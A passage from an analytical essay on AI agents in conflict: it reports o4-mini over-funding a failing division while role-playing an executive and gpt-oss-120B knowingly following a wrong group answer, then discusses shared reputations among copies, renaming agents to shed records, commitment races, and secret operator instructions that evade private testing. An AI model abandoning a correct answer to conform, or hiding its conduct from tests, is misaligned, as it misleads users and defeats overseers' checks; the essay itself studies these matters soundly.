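Barkett and colleagues got o4-mini to escalate on its own by having it play a finance executive who had championed one division for over two decades. The division was failing, his stock options depended on it, and his reputation and job were at risk. He was also going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The researchers told the model that the decision would shape his future and legacy. On average, it gave the failing division 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget.

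This shows that a model with little attachment to its own past choices can still act like a person who is strongly attached to theirs. That matters because companies often give their agents a role to play, and an agent playing a proud negotiator harms an opponent just as much as one that is actually proud.

But we can't tell from the experiment which part of the story mattered. The stock options alone gave the executive a selfish reason to support the division, and the model was explicitly instructed to think as a leader confronting sunk costs and managing a reputation. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, not with the same decision made without the story. The 2,000 trials are also less informative than they sound, because at least half of the answers were exactly 64.61 or 83.60 percent.

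Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B on a famous experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never went along with the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it went along 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt named it. In some replies it gave the correct answer, then said it would follow the group anyway. The model was probably producing the behavior it associated with the experiment. The same may be true of a model that reads about an executive with a legacy to protect, and of the models in simulated crises whose prompts warned them against looking weak.

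A better test would remove one line of the story at a time. If the model escalated only when the story mentioned the executive's reputation, that would show that it connects reputation with persistence, but not that it has a reputation of its own that it wants to protect.

### Many copies with one reputation

AI agents also differ from people in ways that affect strategy. A company can run thousands of copies of the same agent, so anyone who learns how one copy behaves learns something about all of them.

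Suppose an agent is in a dispute over $10, and fighting would cost it $60, so it loses $50 by fighting. Observers who see it fight become 1 percentage point less likely to challenge it in each later encounter, and each challenge would cost it $10. Fighting therefore saves it 10 cents per encounter. If the agent expects 100 more encounters, it saves $10 in total, which is less than the $50 it loses, so it should give way.

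Now suppose the agent is one of 1,000 copies that observers treat as the same agent, and each copy expects 100 more encounters. The fight then saves 100,000 × $0.10, or $10,000, so the company that runs the copies should be willing to spend almost that much on a dispute over $10.

This assumes that one fight changes observers' expectations as much for 1,000 copies as for a single agent. If observers judge the copies by their average record, one fight has only a thousandth of the effect on each later encounter, and the total saving is $10 again. So sharing a reputation raises the stakes most when observers have seen few disputes, or when a single concession is very revealing. It is quite plausible that a single concession by an AI agent would be very revealing, because an argument that makes one copy give in will probably work on the others.

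The copies must also care about one another's results. A copy that cares only about its own future encounters would spend $50 on the fight to gain $10, so it leaves the fighting to the others. Whether agents with a shared reputation fight more may therefore depend on whether developers train them to maximize the company's total profit or each agent's own profit.

### Agents that can start again

A person or country can't easily escape a bad reputation, but an operator can shut down an agent known for giving way and start another under a new name. If this costs $5, no concession can cost the operator more than $5 in lost reputation. In the war of attrition, that would greatly reduce the difference in payoff between winning and conceding, so contests would be shorter.

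Taking a new name may not help an agent escape a bad record, because observers may track the company or the underlying model instead. And if agents often discard bad records, observers will be suspicious of any agent without a record. New agents might then have to fight to prove themselves, much as young prisoners do.

### Policies that others can inspect

Agents might be able to remove observers' uncertainty by showing one another the rules they follow. If suppliers could read the retailer's program, they would know whether it had a strict price limit. The retailer would then not need to turn down good offers to prove it had a limit, and it could not bluff about having one.

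DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* suggests that greater transparency between computer agents might also reduce the losses that private information causes. Clifton's agenda gives the example of two countries that trust the same war simulator. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 10, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would do each of them damage worth 3. Each expects 2 from fighting, but 5 from letting one run of the simulator decide who gets the territory.

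Transparency can also tempt agents to make dangerous commitments. An agent whose opponents can see that it will yield is as open to challenge as Selten's chain store, and might change its own rules so that it never yields. Clifton compares this to two drivers speeding toward each other, each of whom can throw out the steering wheel to show that they can't swerve. A driver has less reason to do this if the other can't see it. In Clifton's version of the game, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1, so each wants to commit first. If both commit at once, neither can swerve and both lose 10.

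Monitoring can prevent some of these disasters, because one side may notice the other preparing a commitment and avoid making its own. Clifton also proposes a more careful kind of commitment, in which an agent promises to carry out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular compromise. Two agents can safely make such promises at the same time if they have the same compromise in mind. Clifton concedes that the method fails if the agents use different rules to choose the compromise or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

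All of this depends on whether an agent follows the rules it shows to others. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, suggests that an AI could make a commitment credible by handing the task to a second agent that must follow instructions others can audit. This would be hard with today's language models, because nobody can tell from a model's billions of parameters when it will concede. An opponent with a copy of the same model could instead test it in private against thousands of threats. But if the real agent has secret instructions from its operator, those tests may not show when it will concede.
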